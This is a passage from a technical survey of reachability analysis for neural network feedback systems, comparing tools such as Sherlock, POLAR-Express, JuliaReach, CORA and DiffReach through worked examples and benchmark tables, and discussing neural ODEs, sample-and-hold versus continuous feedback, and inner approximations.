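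Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, show the same failure on TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside. The plant has four state variables, and the controller has 300 ReLU neurons and a control period of 1. They used Flow\* for the plant and their own tool Sherlock for the network. Sherlock finds a ReLU network's output range by mixed-integer programming. The start set was only 0.01 wide in each variable, yet after two control periods the computed set was too large for the analysis to continue. This combination of tools failed on all ten of their main benchmarks.

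A further loss occurs when the two tools represent sets differently. A Taylor model of the plant's state has to be converted to a zonotope or a star set for the network, and the result has to be converted back. The easy way is to enclose the set in a box, which also discards the dependencies between state variables. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) point out in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* that the loss recurs in every control period and accumulates.

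### Fitting a polynomial to the network

Dutta and colleagues' remedy is to give the plant analysis a formula for the command instead of a range. In each control period, their method does the following:

1. Sample states from the current set, run the network on them, and fit a polynomial p to the outputs by least squares. The fit penalises large coefficients, which would make the later steps expensive.
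2. Divide the set into boxes and replace p in each box by a linear function that stays within a chosen tolerance of it.
3. Encode the network and these linear pieces as a mixed-integer linear program, and solve it for the largest and smallest difference between them. Adding the tolerance gives an interval J that bounds the error of p.
4. Substitute the Taylor model of the state into p + J, and pass the result to Flow\* as the command.

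Only the error bound has to be rigorous, as with the quadratic fits to single activations. The sampling in step 1 can miss a narrow spike in the network's output without making the result unsound, because the optimisation in step 3 will find it.

For the running example, least squares returns exactly -2x and the optimisation proves that the error is 0. The next state is then x₀ + 0.25(-2x₀) = 0.5x₀, with no excess at all. TORA is nearly as favourable. On a set 0.1 wide in each variable, the fitted polynomial is

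0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ - 0.69x₃ - 2.1x₄

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001, and the error is at most 0.018. The linear part varies by ±0.217 over the set. Only about 8% of the command's range is therefore independent of the state, whereas a tool that passes a range treats all of it as independent. With the polynomial, the analysis of TORA covered all 20 control periods.

The method took between 6.5 and 57 seconds on nine benchmarks with two to four state variables, and 1,081 seconds on a model of a car, almost all of it in Flow\*. It also handled a quadrotor with 17 state variables, from a start set at most 0.01 wide. Dutta and colleagues name two weaknesses. A large start set needs either a high-degree polynomial or a large error bound, and trajectories that spread apart before they converge can make the error explode.

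The implementation is for ReLU networks and has to repeat the fit for every command, which limits it in practice. When Schilling and colleagues ran Sherlock on a double pendulum with two commands, its sets diverged after seven control periods, even with each dimension of the start set split into 30,000 pieces.

*ReachNN* (2019) uses Bernstein polynomials instead of regression. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced grid points, so the tool only needs to evaluate the network. This works for any activation function, as long as the network has a known Lipschitz constant. To bound the error, the tool finds the largest difference between the network and the polynomial over many sample points, then adds an allowance for the inputs between those points, proportional to the Lipschitz constant and the spacing.

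Bernstein polynomials reproduce linear functions exactly, so in the running example the polynomial is again -2x. Even so, with 100 sample points on [-1, 1] and the true Lipschitz constant of 2, the error bound is 0.04. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices, a common way to estimate the constant, gives 4 and doubles the error bound to 0.08. Schilling and colleagues note that such estimates tend to be conservative, and they usually get worse with each layer.

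The number of samples is a bigger problem. A hundred points per axis requires 10,000 evaluations for two state variables and 100 million for four. Wang and colleagues write that methods that approximate the whole network cannot handle more than a few dimensions. This seems too broad for regression, given the quadrotor, but it is fair for any method that needs a grid.

### Turning the network into a differential equation

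Verisig, which Ivanov and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids the exchange by making the network part of the plant. The sigmoid satisfies a differential equation. For a fixed input x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then

dg/dt = x g(1 - g), with g(0) = ½ and g(1) = σ(x).

Evaluating a neuron therefore means solving this equation from g = ½ over one unit of artificial time. For tanh the equation is dg/dt = x(1 - g²), starting from 0. Verisig assigns each layer its own interval of artificial time, during which the physical state stays constant. The whole loop becomes a sequence of differential equations, which Flow\* analyses with Taylor models. Near x = 0, the Taylor model of the sigmoid is 0.5 + 0.25x - 0.0208x³ plus a remainder, so the command is still expressed as a function of the state.

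Schilling and colleagues explain that the method does not apply to ReLU and that every neuron adds a variable to the differential equation. Solvers based on Taylor models do not handle a few dozen variables well, and a modest controller has more neurons than that.

### Taylor models through the layers

Verisig 2.0, POLAR and its successor POLAR-Express pass Taylor models through the network directly. The polynomials have the initial state x₀ as their variable throughout the analysis, so the command in the fiftieth period is still a polynomial in x₀, as is the state. For each layer, POLAR-Express does the following:

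1. Apply the weights and constants to the incoming Taylor models.
2. Bound each neuron's incoming sum by an interval, and approximate the activation on it by a polynomial.
3. Bound the error of that polynomial.
4. Substitute the Taylor model of the incoming sum into the polynomial, move terms above the chosen degree into the remainder, and add the error from step 3.

Verisig 2.0 requires differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU. POLAR accepts any continuous activation because it can use Bernstein polynomials as well as Taylor expansions. The grid for the Bernstein polynomials stays small because each activation has only one input.

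POLAR tries both polynomials and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after step 4. This can be the slightly less accurate polynomial if its coefficients are smaller, because the substitution multiplies the incoming remainder by roughly the polynomial's slope.

For ReLU, POLAR-Express shifts the Bernstein polynomial p down by p(0)/2 and uses ±p(0)/2 as the remainder. This works because a Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never falls below the function, and for ReLU the gap is largest at 0. On [-1, 1] the degree-2 polynomial is 0.25(x + 1)², the same quadratic that Kochdumper and colleagues use, so the running example again gives N(x) ∈ -2x + [-0.5, 0.5]. Raising the degree to 4 only reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.375. In one test with a ReLU controller, the rule produced tighter sets than POLAR and reduced the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

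These tools don't convert between set types, but they can still lose the link between state and command, because only the polynomial part of a Taylor model preserves it. In the running example (α = 0.5), the state after one period is 0.5x₀ plus a remainder of ±0.25, and the network's response should cancel half of that remainder in the next period. A plain interval remainder loses this cancellation, as the unrolled forward bounds did, so the radius is again 0.81 instead of 0.56. After a few more periods, the remainder is larger than the start set.

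The techniques for plant remainders from the previous section can fix this. For instance, shrink wrapping would turn the state after one period into the polynomial 0.75ε, with no remainder, and the next radius would be 0.56.

POLAR-Express also keeps remainders symbolic from layer to layer inside the network. At the output it encloses them in an ordinary interval, which loses the information about which part of the command's remainder came from the state's remainder. The method therefore depends on remainders staying small, which in practice requires small start sets or high polynomial degrees.

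### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

Schilling and colleagues accept that the plant and the network need different sets, and try to lose as little as possible in the conversion. Their method is part of JuliaReach. Suppose that two state variables have the Taylor models

x₁ = 1.7 - 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a² and x₂ = 1.2 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.6b²,

with a and b in [-1, 1]. A zonotope can represent the linear terms exactly. The term 0.6a² lies in [0, 0.6], which is 0.3 ± 0.3, and the same holds for 0.6b². The tool gives each of these intervals a new symbol, and the zonotope is

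x₁ = 2.0 - 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.3c and x₂ = 1.5 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.3d.

This can be converted back into a Taylor model without further loss, because c and d each affect only one coordinate and can serve as that coordinate's remainder. Zonotopes with more symbols generally cannot be written exactly as Taylor models. The tool therefore uses Girard's rule to reduce the network's output to this form before converting it.

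JuliaReach converts only a copy of the state for the network. The plant analysis continues from the original Taylor model, including its nonlinear terms, and replaces only the command. This preserves dependencies between state variables from one period to the next, which would be lost if the tool enclosed the state in a box. In the published algorithm, however, the command's Taylor model has its own variables, one per command, so it captures how the commands vary together but not how they vary with the state. For this reason, Wang and colleagues count JuliaReach among the tools that pass ranges.

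The method works with any activation function that a zonotope method can handle and any plant that a Taylor model method can handle. JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse all the problems in the 2021 edition of the competition on neural network control loops. Schilling and colleagues also compared JuliaReach with Sherlock on six of the problems, using controllers modified to suit Sherlock in four of them.

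| Problem | State variables | Commands | JuliaReach (seconds) | Sherlock (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 2 | 93 | 526 |
| TORA | 4 | 1 | 2,040 | 30 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 | 4 | diverged |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 | 29 | diverged |

JuliaReach had to split the start set for the unicycle and for TORA, where the zonotope enclosure of the network was too coarse. The unicycle reaches its target only at the last moment, and the unsplit analysis proved three of the four required bounds and narrowly missed the fourth. Splitting the start set into 24 boxes was enough to prove all four. TORA needed far more splitting, and Sherlock's polynomial was clearly the better choice for it.

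CORA needs no conversion because it uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. Its layer method covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Symbols can run through the network and into the plant, and each new error gets its own symbol, so a polynomial zonotope can also preserve the link for errors, which a plain remainder loses. The losses come instead from periodically reducing the number of terms.

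### Inserting linear bounds into Taylor models

The linear bounds from CROWN are formulas for the command, so they can replace a fitted polynomial. CROWN-Reach, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, uses them this way. According to a brief description by Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN or its tuned version bounds the network, Flow\* computes Taylor models for the plant, and the tool combines the two symbolically. It accepts ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations, as well as skip connections. The network analysis can run on a GPU, while the Taylor models run on CPU cores. In July 2026 the developers were still preparing a paper detailing the algorithm, and it does not appear to have come out by early December.

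*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, from May 2026, does give the details of a similar method, called DiffReach. It relies on a simple observation. A linear Taylor model c + Az + I, where z is the vector of initial variables, is the same thing as a lower and an upper linear bound with equal slopes. If CROWN has to use the same slope for both bounds, its output is already a Taylor model. One control period then works as follows:

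1. Write the current state as c + Az + r, with r in the remainder I.
2. Add this formula to the front of the network as an extra linear layer, whose inputs are z and r.
3. Run CROWN on the extended network with equal slopes. The result is a linear Taylor model of the command in terms of z.
4. Append the command to the state and compute the plant's Taylor model by Picard iteration, in several short steps.

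Step 2 matters because CROWN normally takes a box as input. If the state set is a thin diagonal parallelogram, the box around it consists mostly of states that cannot occur, and the bounds have to hold for them too. The extra layer lets CROWN work on the box of z instead, which is exact for the linear part. Requiring equal slopes adds no restriction in the running example, where the two bounds are parallel for every α. For a single ReLU on [-1, 1], it forces α = 0.5, so a tuned version of CROWN would lose much of its freedom to choose α.

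The DiffReach paper says earlier tools, including POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically connect the network and plant analyses through intervals only. This seems inconsistent with POLAR-Express, which passes Taylor models through every layer. For CROWN-Reach, both descriptions could be right if the tool gives CROWN a box and then substitutes the state's Taylor model into the resulting bounds. That would preserve the link between state and command, but with looser bounds.

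To run faster, DiffReach omits the higher-degree terms that POLAR-Express uses. On a graphics processor, it took 0.20 seconds to enclose 100 steps of a swarm of six coupled quadrotors (72 state variables) and 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor (12 state variables). Along the position axes, its sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. For a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables, the set for the tip was about twice as wide as the simulated set in one direction and 1.75 times as wide in the other.

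### Computation

The methods differ most in how their work grows with the network and with the number n of state variables.

| Method | Growth with the network | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (Sherlock) | exponential in the undecided ReLUs at worst; one run per command | about n²/2 coefficients at degree 2, plus the linear pieces |
| Bernstein polynomials of the whole network (ReachNN) | one evaluation per sample | exponential |
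| Differential equation (Verisig) | one extra variable per neuron | as for the plant alone, with the neurons added |
| Taylor models by layer (POLAR-Express) | one polynomial per neuron; quadratic in the number of layers | one term per monomial |
| Conversion to zonotopes (JuliaReach) | as for zonotopes | as for the plant alone |
| Linear Taylor models (DiffReach) | as for backward linear bounds | n² numbers per set |

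The number of monomials limits POLAR-Express. A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables can have 1,820 terms, and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons needs 192 such polynomials in every control period. Computing them in parallel helps with large networks, but the overhead makes the tool slower on the smallest ones.

For all the methods, computation time grows in proportion to the number of control periods as long as the sets stay small. If the sets become large, later periods take longer because the plant analysis needs more attempts or shorter steps to enclose them. A faster but looser network method can therefore make the whole analysis slower.

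### A comparison from 2023

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six alternatives, including their own baseline, which computed the command's range with α,β-CROWN and passed it to Flow\* as an interval. Of the 29 test problems, 24 came from pairing each of six small plants, with two to four state variables, with four controllers. The other five were separate systems, the largest a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller of three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. For each problem, they tuned every tool to produce sets of similar size where possible, then compared running times. A tool settled a problem if it proved or disproved the requirement.

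| Tool | Problems attempted | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 29 | 29 |
| CORA | 28 | 25 |
| JuliaReach | 28 | 18 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 17 | 13 |
| RINO | 17 | 12 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | 29 | 2 |
| NNV | 29 | 0 |

The baseline's result is the clearest evidence that it matters how sets pass between the network and the plant. The baseline joined the best network verifier of its time to one of the best plant solvers, but it settled only two of 29 problems. It was also slow, running for 1,806 seconds on adaptive cruise control without an answer, while POLAR-Express needed 2.8 seconds. Verisig 2.0, which like POLAR-Express preserves the link between state and command, took 1,980 seconds on that problem, so preserving the link does not guarantee speed.

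CORA and RINO did much better than the baseline, although Wang and colleagues group them with it as tools that compute ranges. This category is rather coarse, because polynomial zonotopes can represent how state and command vary together even though they do not express the state as a function of x₀.

POLAR-Express was not always the fastest. On a satellite-style attitude control problem, CORA took 1.9 seconds and POLAR-Express 8.6. On a spacecraft docking problem, they took 33.5 and 45.5 seconds. POLAR-Express was the only tool to finish the 12-variable quadrotor problem, which took it about nine minutes. NNV and Verisig 2.0 failed in the first control period, the baseline failed after three, and JuliaReach's sets grew too large after 25. CORA's sets for the quadrotor did not contain some simulated trajectories, so they were not valid enclosures. CORA's results on one of the small plants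 also disagreed with those of the other tools, which casts doubt on three of the 25 problems it settled.

The developers of the winning tool ran this comparison and chose the settings for its competitors. Some failures were ordinary bugs, such as divisions by zero in RINO. JuliaReach took 16 to 20 seconds on every small plant, even the easy ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to memory allocation, but they also timed each problem's first run, which in Julia includes compiling the code. The ranking covers the 2023 versions of the tools and did not yet include CROWN-Reach or DiffReach.

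### Why frequent control can make the sets larger

A controller that reads the state more often usually controls better, but the analysis must then exchange sets between the network and the plant more often. Suppose that each exchange leaves an error of e in the command and enlarges the state set by s, for instance through a conversion. The command error acts on the plant for one control period of length δ, so it moves the state by about δe. Over a time T there are T/δ periods, so these errors add up to about Te, whatever the period. The enlargements of the state set add up to Ts/δ, so halving the control period doubles their total, as with the fixed loss per integration step in the previous section.

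Losing the link between state and command has a milder effect, because the wrong command also acts for only one period. In the running example the set grows by a factor of 1 + 2δ per period if the tool passes only a range, and shrinks by a factor of 1 - δ with the linear bounds (α = 0.5). After one unit of time, the radii are:

| Control period | Truth | Range only | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
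| 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 5.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 6.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 7.2 | 0.37 |

Both computed radii grow as the period gets shorter, but they level off at e² ≈ 7.4 and 1/e ≈ 0.37. If a conversion added 0.01 to the radius at every exchange, the radius would not level off. Not counting any later growth, these additions would total 0.04 at a period of 0.25 and 1 at a period of 0.01.

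Analyzing a longer horizon causes the same problem as running the controller more often. The DiffReach paper reports the volume of its sets relative to simulation for a quadrotor with a network controller. The median ratio was 1.9 at the original horizon and 18.6 at five times that length, excluding the 42% of runs in which the sets did not stay finite.

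## Networks that act continuously inside the differential equation

As the control period shrinks towards zero, a sample-and-hold loop approaches continuous feedback, an idealisation in which the network's output follows the state at every instant. The loop is then a single differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, N(x)), so the analysis has no control periods to step through and no need to pass sets between two tools. The running example becomes dx/dt = N(x) = -2x, whose solution is x₀e^(-2t). After one unit of time, the true reachable set is [-0.135, 0.135].

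### A box with moving faces

One fast way to enclose such a system is to follow only the faces of a box. The method needs an inclusion function for f, which takes a box and returns an interval for each component of f, containing every value that component takes on the box. Interval arithmetic provides one. The minimal inclusion function returns the smallest such intervals, but it is usually too hard to compute.

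Let the box at time t consist of all states with aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ. The embedding system has 2n equations, one for each face:

- daᵢ/dt is a lower bound on fᵢ over the face where xᵢ = aᵢ.
- dbᵢ/dt is an upper bound on fᵢ over the face where xᵢ = bᵢ.

A single solution of these 2n equations encloses all solutions of the original n. To leave the box, a trajectory would have to cross a face, say the one at xᵢ = bᵢ. When it touches that face, its i-th coordinate changes at the rate fᵢ(x), and the face moves outward at least as fast, so the trajectory can't cross it. This argument needs more care when the two speeds are equal, a case that Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) handle with a classical comparison lemma in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*. They first show that if the embedding system uses the exact bounds on each face, a box that starts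 inside another box stays inside it. The same holds for a single trajectory, which is a box of width zero. The lemma then extends the result to looser bounds.

The method allows disturbances because the bounds can also cover every admissible one. It works for ReLU networks too, since f only has to be locally Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded on every bounded region.

### Where to bound the network

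In the running example the box is [-r, r]. If we bound the network over the whole box, its output can be as high as 2r, so the upper face moves outward at speed 2r and the radius grows as e^(2t). But on the upper face x = r, so the network outputs -2r. Using that value gives the correct radius, which shrinks as e^(-2t).

An earlier paper, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, compares three ways to bound the network with CROWN:

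- **Global.** Run CROWN on the whole box and use the resulting range for every face.
- **Hybrid.** Run CROWN on the whole box, but evaluate its linear bounds separately on each face.
- **Local.** Run CROWN again on each face.

The hybrid version works because CROWN's linear bounds for a box hold on every smaller box inside it, including the faces. Jafarpour and colleagues call such a bound a localised inclusion function. In the running example, the upper linear bound is -(1 + 2α)x + r, which equals -2αr at x = r. The results after one unit of time are:

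| Bound on the network | Speed of the upper face | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range over the whole box | 2r | 7.4 |
| Hybrid, α = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hybrid, α = 0.5 | -r | 0.37 |
| Hybrid, α = 1 | -2r | 0.135 |
| Local | -2r | 0.135 |

The values 7.4 and 0.37 are the limits of the sample-and-hold radii as the control period goes to zero. The local bound is exact here because each face of a one-dimensional box is a single point.

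The global and hybrid versions need one CROWN run per integration step, while the local version needs more runs as the number of state variables grows. Jafarpour and colleagues tested all three on a vehicle model with four state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. The hybrid and local boxes were close in size and much smaller than the global ones. The hybrid version took about as long as the global one, and the local version took much longer, so the hybrid version is the sensible default.

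They also prove that for ReLU networks the local box lies inside the hybrid box, which lies inside the global one. The proof assumes that CROWN's bounds never loosen when the input box shrinks. This is true if each ReLU's lower slope α stays fixed, but it can fail if α is reset for each box. For example, a common rule sets α = 1 on [-1, 2], so the lower bound at 0.5 is 0.5, the exact value of ReLU. On the smaller box [-1, 0.5] the rule sets α = 0, and the lower bound at 0.5 drops to 0.

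### Cancellation between the plant and the network

With several state variables, fixing one coordinate on a face leaves the others free, and dependency loss can return. Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate this with a plant that has two state variables and a linear controller in place of a network:

dx₁/dt = -2x₁ + x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁ - 2x₂ + u, with u = -3x₁ - 3x₂.

Take the box [-1, 1] × [-1, 1] and its upper face, x₂ = 1. Over the whole box, u can be as high as 6, and with that bound the face moves outward at speed 1 - 2 + 6 = 5. The "interconnection-based" approach bounds u on the face alone, which gives u ≤ 0 and a speed of -1, but it still treats x₁ in the plant and x₁ in the controller as if they varied independently. If we substitute the controller's formula first, the two x₁ terms partly cancel, leaving dx₂/dt = -2x₁ - 5x₂. The speed is then at most 2 - 5 = -3, which is exact. Jafarpour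 and colleagues call this the "interaction-based" approach.

The difference affects what one can prove. A box is called invariant if no trajectory leaves it, and an invariant box proves safety for all time. If one uses the range of u over the whole box, no box around the origin can be proved invariant. The interconnection-based approach proves invariance for boxes whose width is between 0.5 and 1.25 times their height, and the interaction-based approach raises the upper limit to 2.5.

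For a nonlinear plant, there is no single matrix to combine with the controller's formula. The interaction-based approach instead does the following:

1. Bound the partial derivatives of f with respect to the state and the command over the current box.
2. Expand f around a corner of the box. Measured from a corner, each variable can only change in one direction, so the sign of each change is known.
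3. Insert CROWN's upper or lower linear bound for the command, depending on the sign of the derivative that multiplies it.
4. Add up the terms in each state variable, and only then bound the result on the face.

For linear plants, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that this never gives a looser box than the interconnection-based approach. For nonlinear plants, either can be tighter, because bounding derivatives also loses information. For (x₁ + x₂)² on [-0.1, 0.1] × [-0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 0.04], while a refined version of the corner expansion gives [-0.08, 0.08]. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ on the same box, the corner expansion gives the exact range, [-0.18, 0.22], and interval arithmetic gives [-0.22, 0.22]. Evaluating both functions took 2 microseconds with interval arithmetic and 228 with the corner expansion.

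The same trade-off appeared on a bicycle model. The basic interaction-based approach gave tighter bounds at first, but it lost this advantage as the growing box loosened the derivative bounds. Intersecting the two approaches' bounds at every step helped, as did the refined expansion, which lets one variable vary at a time.

### Run times

The main advantage of the embedding system is speed. Jafarpour and colleagues measured it on a platoon of vehicles with four state variables each. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and the others follow it with a conventional controller. The times, in seconds, are for enclosing the reachable states over 1.5 time units.

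| State variables | Interconnection | Interaction | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 36 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | failed |

POLAR and JuliaReach had a slightly easier problem, without disturbances or the limit on acceleration. However, the network doesn't grow with the platoon, so the table shows how the methods scale with the size of the plant but not with the size of the controller. The table also compares only time, although the sets used by the other two tools can represent correlations between state variables and a box can't.

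This weakness showed on the competition benchmarks, which the group analysed with a version adapted to sample-and-hold. The method proved adaptive cruise control safe in 0.40 seconds, compared with 1.4 for POLAR and 0.26 for JuliaReach. It handled four start sets for spacecraft docking in 0.24 seconds, compared with 44 for POLAR. TORA took 5.6 seconds, compared with 0.14 for POLAR, and needed extra bounds on x₁ + x₂ and x₁ - x₂ to limit wrapping. The method could not prove the remaining benchmarks because too much excess width built up over their long time horizons.

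One can also split a box into smaller ones, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) does. With this splitting, a discrete-time version of the method took 0.10 seconds on the double integrator and gave a set of area 0.062, compared with 0.21 seconds and an area of 0.15 for Reach-LP with four parts.

The theorem applies to the exact solution of the embedding system, but Jafarpour and colleagues compute that solution with Euler's method and report no bound on its error, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the computed box. In the running example with exact face bounds, Euler's method with a step of 0.01 gives a radius of 0.1326 at time 1, while the true radius is 0.1353, so the computed box misses some reachable states. In practice the excess width of the box usually covers such a small error, but a proof would have to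 account for it. Bounding the error should take little computation, because the embedding system starts from a single point instead of a set. However, the system's right-hand side has kinks wherever a minimum or maximum switches from one term to another, so high-order Taylor expansions don't apply directly.

### From boxes to polytopes

Even exact bounds on each face don't prevent wrapping. On Moore's undamped oscillator, each face of a square box moves outward at a speed equal to the box's half-width, so the box again grows by a factor of about 535 per turn.

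Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, solve this by letting the faces turn. Their set consists of all x with

p ≤ M(x - c) ≤ q,

where c is the state on one central trajectory, the rows of the matrix M give the directions of the faces, and the vectors p and q, called offsets, give their distances from c. For a linear system dx/dt = Ax, the product M(x - c) changes at the rate (dM/dt + MA)(x - c). If M follows the equation dM/dt = -MA, called the adjoint equation, this rate is 0. The offsets then stay constant and the set is exact. For the oscillator, the faces turn with the flow and the set keeps its size.

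For a nonlinear system, A is the matrix of derivatives of f at c, so it changes as c moves along the central trajectory. The linear terms still cancel, leaving a remainder that depends on second derivatives and on the square of the distance from c. The offsets only have to cover this remainder, which shrinks to about a quarter when the set's width is halved.

Harapanahalli and Coogan tested the method on two systems, neither of which included a neural network. The first was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system whose trajectories settle into a repeating cycle. Starting from a box 0.25 wide and 0.0025 high, they computed slightly more than one cycle in 0.0076 seconds, excluding compilation. The set passed back through the starting box, which they take as verification that the cycle is stable. The same theory covers ellipsoids, which they tested on a robot arm with four state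 variables. That computation took 18.6 seconds and required solving a semidefinite program at each of 1,000 steps to bound the ellipsoids' growth.

The tool immrax extends the polytope method to networks. It is written in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for graphics processors. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it offers both the interval and polytope methods, and for the polytope method it runs CROWN with equal slopes, as DiffReach does. The network's linear part can then enter the adjoint equation with the plant's, while the gap between the bounds goes into the offsets. In the running example with α = 0.5, M grows as e^(2t) and the offsets as eᵗ, so the radius shrinks as e^(-t). This is no better than the box's result, because a one-dimensional set has no faces to rotate.

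### Neural ordinary differential equations

In a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, the network is the right-hand side, dx/dt = N(x). Researchers use neural ODEs to learn a system's dynamics from data and to classify inputs. In a classifier, the input flows for a fixed time before a final layer assigns a label. The running example under continuous feedback is a very small neural ODE, so the face bounds apply to it unchanged.

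When a network acts only as the controller, many of the system's equations are exact. For example, position changes at the rate given by the velocity, whatever the network does. In a neural ODE, the network models the dynamics and computes every derivative, so its relaxation error enters every coordinate. A neural ODE also has no separate plant formula whose terms could cancel with the network's, but this makes the embedding system simpler, since CROWN's linear bounds on the faces already describe the whole system.

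Smoothness also matters more when the network acts continuously. A ReLU neural ODE has a unique solution from each starting point, but the solution's second derivative can jump when the solution crosses from one linear region of the network to another. The box tests from the Picard method still work, but Taylor expansions of order 2 or higher in time need either a smooth activation such as tanh or separate treatment of each crossing.

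The biggest difference is that a proof about a learned model applies to the physical system only if we also bound the model's error. If the true derivative is always within e of the network's output, we can account for the error by adding a disturbance in [-e, e] to that output. In the running example the radius then obeys dr/dt = -2r + e and settles at e/2, so an error of 0.1 leaves a permanent uncertainty of ±0.05. A system whose trajectories spread apart would amplify the same error without limit. Usually we can only estimate e from test data, which gives no guarantee between the data points.

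This problem doesn't arise for classifiers, because the neural ODE is the entire system being verified. However, the software runs it with a numerical solver. If that solver takes fixed Euler steps, the deployed classifier is an iterated map, and the proof should cover that map instead of the flow.

There are fewer dedicated tools for neural ODEs than for controllers. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) extended an existing network verifier into a tool called NNVODE, which accepts neural ODEs with varying architectures and layers. They tested it on classifiers, control problems and models of dynamical systems, and compared it with general reachability tools on the problems those tools could handle.

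In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues showed that their hardness results for iterated ReLU networks also hold for discretised trajectories of neural ODEs with only five state variables, with the same dependence on how the time limit is written. Their proof uses a known correspondence between neural ODEs and networks with leaky ReLU, which is invertible because it has a small positive slope for negative inputs. They leave the extension to smooth activations open.

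They conclude that verifiers slow down over long integration times because of the problem itself, not any solver's design. This holds in the worst case, but a neural ODE that pulls states together, like the running example, can be easy to verify over any horizon. The theorem also covers only discretised trajectories, not the continuous flow.

### Continuous feedback and sample-and-hold are different systems

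Modeling a digital controller as continuous feedback changes the system's behavior. In the running example, a controller that holds its command for a period δ multiplies the state by 1 - 2δ over that period, while continuous feedback multiplies it by e^(-2δ).

| Period | Held | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 1.25 | -1.5 | 0.082 |

With a period of 0.25, the held loop converges faster than the continuous one, because it keeps applying the stronger command from the start of the period as the state approaches zero. With a period of 1.25, each step carries the state past zero to 1.5 times its previous distance, so the held loop diverges while the continuous one still converges. A controller proved correct for continuous feedback would therefore fail when a computer runs it at that rate.

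The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the state must be within 0.55 of zero at time 0.25. The held loop with period 0.25 meets this requirement from every initial state in [-1, 1], but the continuous loop violates it from x₀ = 1.

The face argument depends on continuous feedback. Under sample-and-hold, a state on the upper face now may have been somewhere else when the controller last read it, so bounding the network on the current face isn't sound. One fix is to treat the held command as N(x) plus an error. If the network's output changes at most K times as fast as its input and the state moves at speed at most v, this error is at most Kvδ. The error is small when the sampling period δ is short, but the proof must include it.

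The 2026 competition on neural network control loops produced a clear case of disagreement between the two systems. The benchmark is an inverted pendulum that starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. The controller has a period of 0.05 seconds, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 from time 0.5 to time 1. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

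| Tool | Feedback | Result | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | sample-and-hold | verified | 0.647 |
| CORA | sample-and-hold | verified | 4.083 |
| JuliaReach | sample-and-hold | verified | 4.137 |
| immrax | continuous | violated | 0.028 |

immrax supports only continuous feedback, so its developers reinterpreted the benchmark. Their evidence for the violation is a simulation from the upper corner of the start set, with the largest angle and velocity, in which the pendulum is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds. The four results don't contradict each other, because a deadline that one loop meets can be slightly too early for the other, as in the running example. For a pendulum whose controller really does read the state every 0.05 seconds, the three sample-and-hold proofs are the relevant ones, and immrax's shorter run time is for a different problem.

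## Proving that states are reached: inner approximations

When an outer enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, an inner approximation can prove that the system actually reaches some of them. Goubault and Putot give an example with the plant B1 and a sigmoid controller. The variable x₁ starts between 0.8 and 0.9, and values above 1 are unsafe. Their outer enclosure and inner approximation both rise above 1, so the system does reach unsafe states.

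A simulation could expose the same violation, but an inner approximation also shows how far it extends by giving an interval in which the system can reach every value. Inner approximations can also prove that a system can reach desired states. If the inner approximation contains a target region and the outer enclosure contains no unsafe states, the system can reach every point of the target without a violation. Goubault and Putot call this the sweep-avoid property.

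### The mean-value theorem

Running f on many sample inputs doesn't produce an inner approximation, because finitely many outputs leave gaps. Goubault and Putot close the gaps with bounds on the slope, building on Alexandre Goldsztejn's work on generalised intervals. Let X be an interval with centre c and radius r, and let f have a continuous derivative whose absolute value lies between m and M on X. Then

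[f(c) - mr, f(c) + mr] ⊆ f(X) ⊆ [f(c) - Mr, f(c) + Mr].

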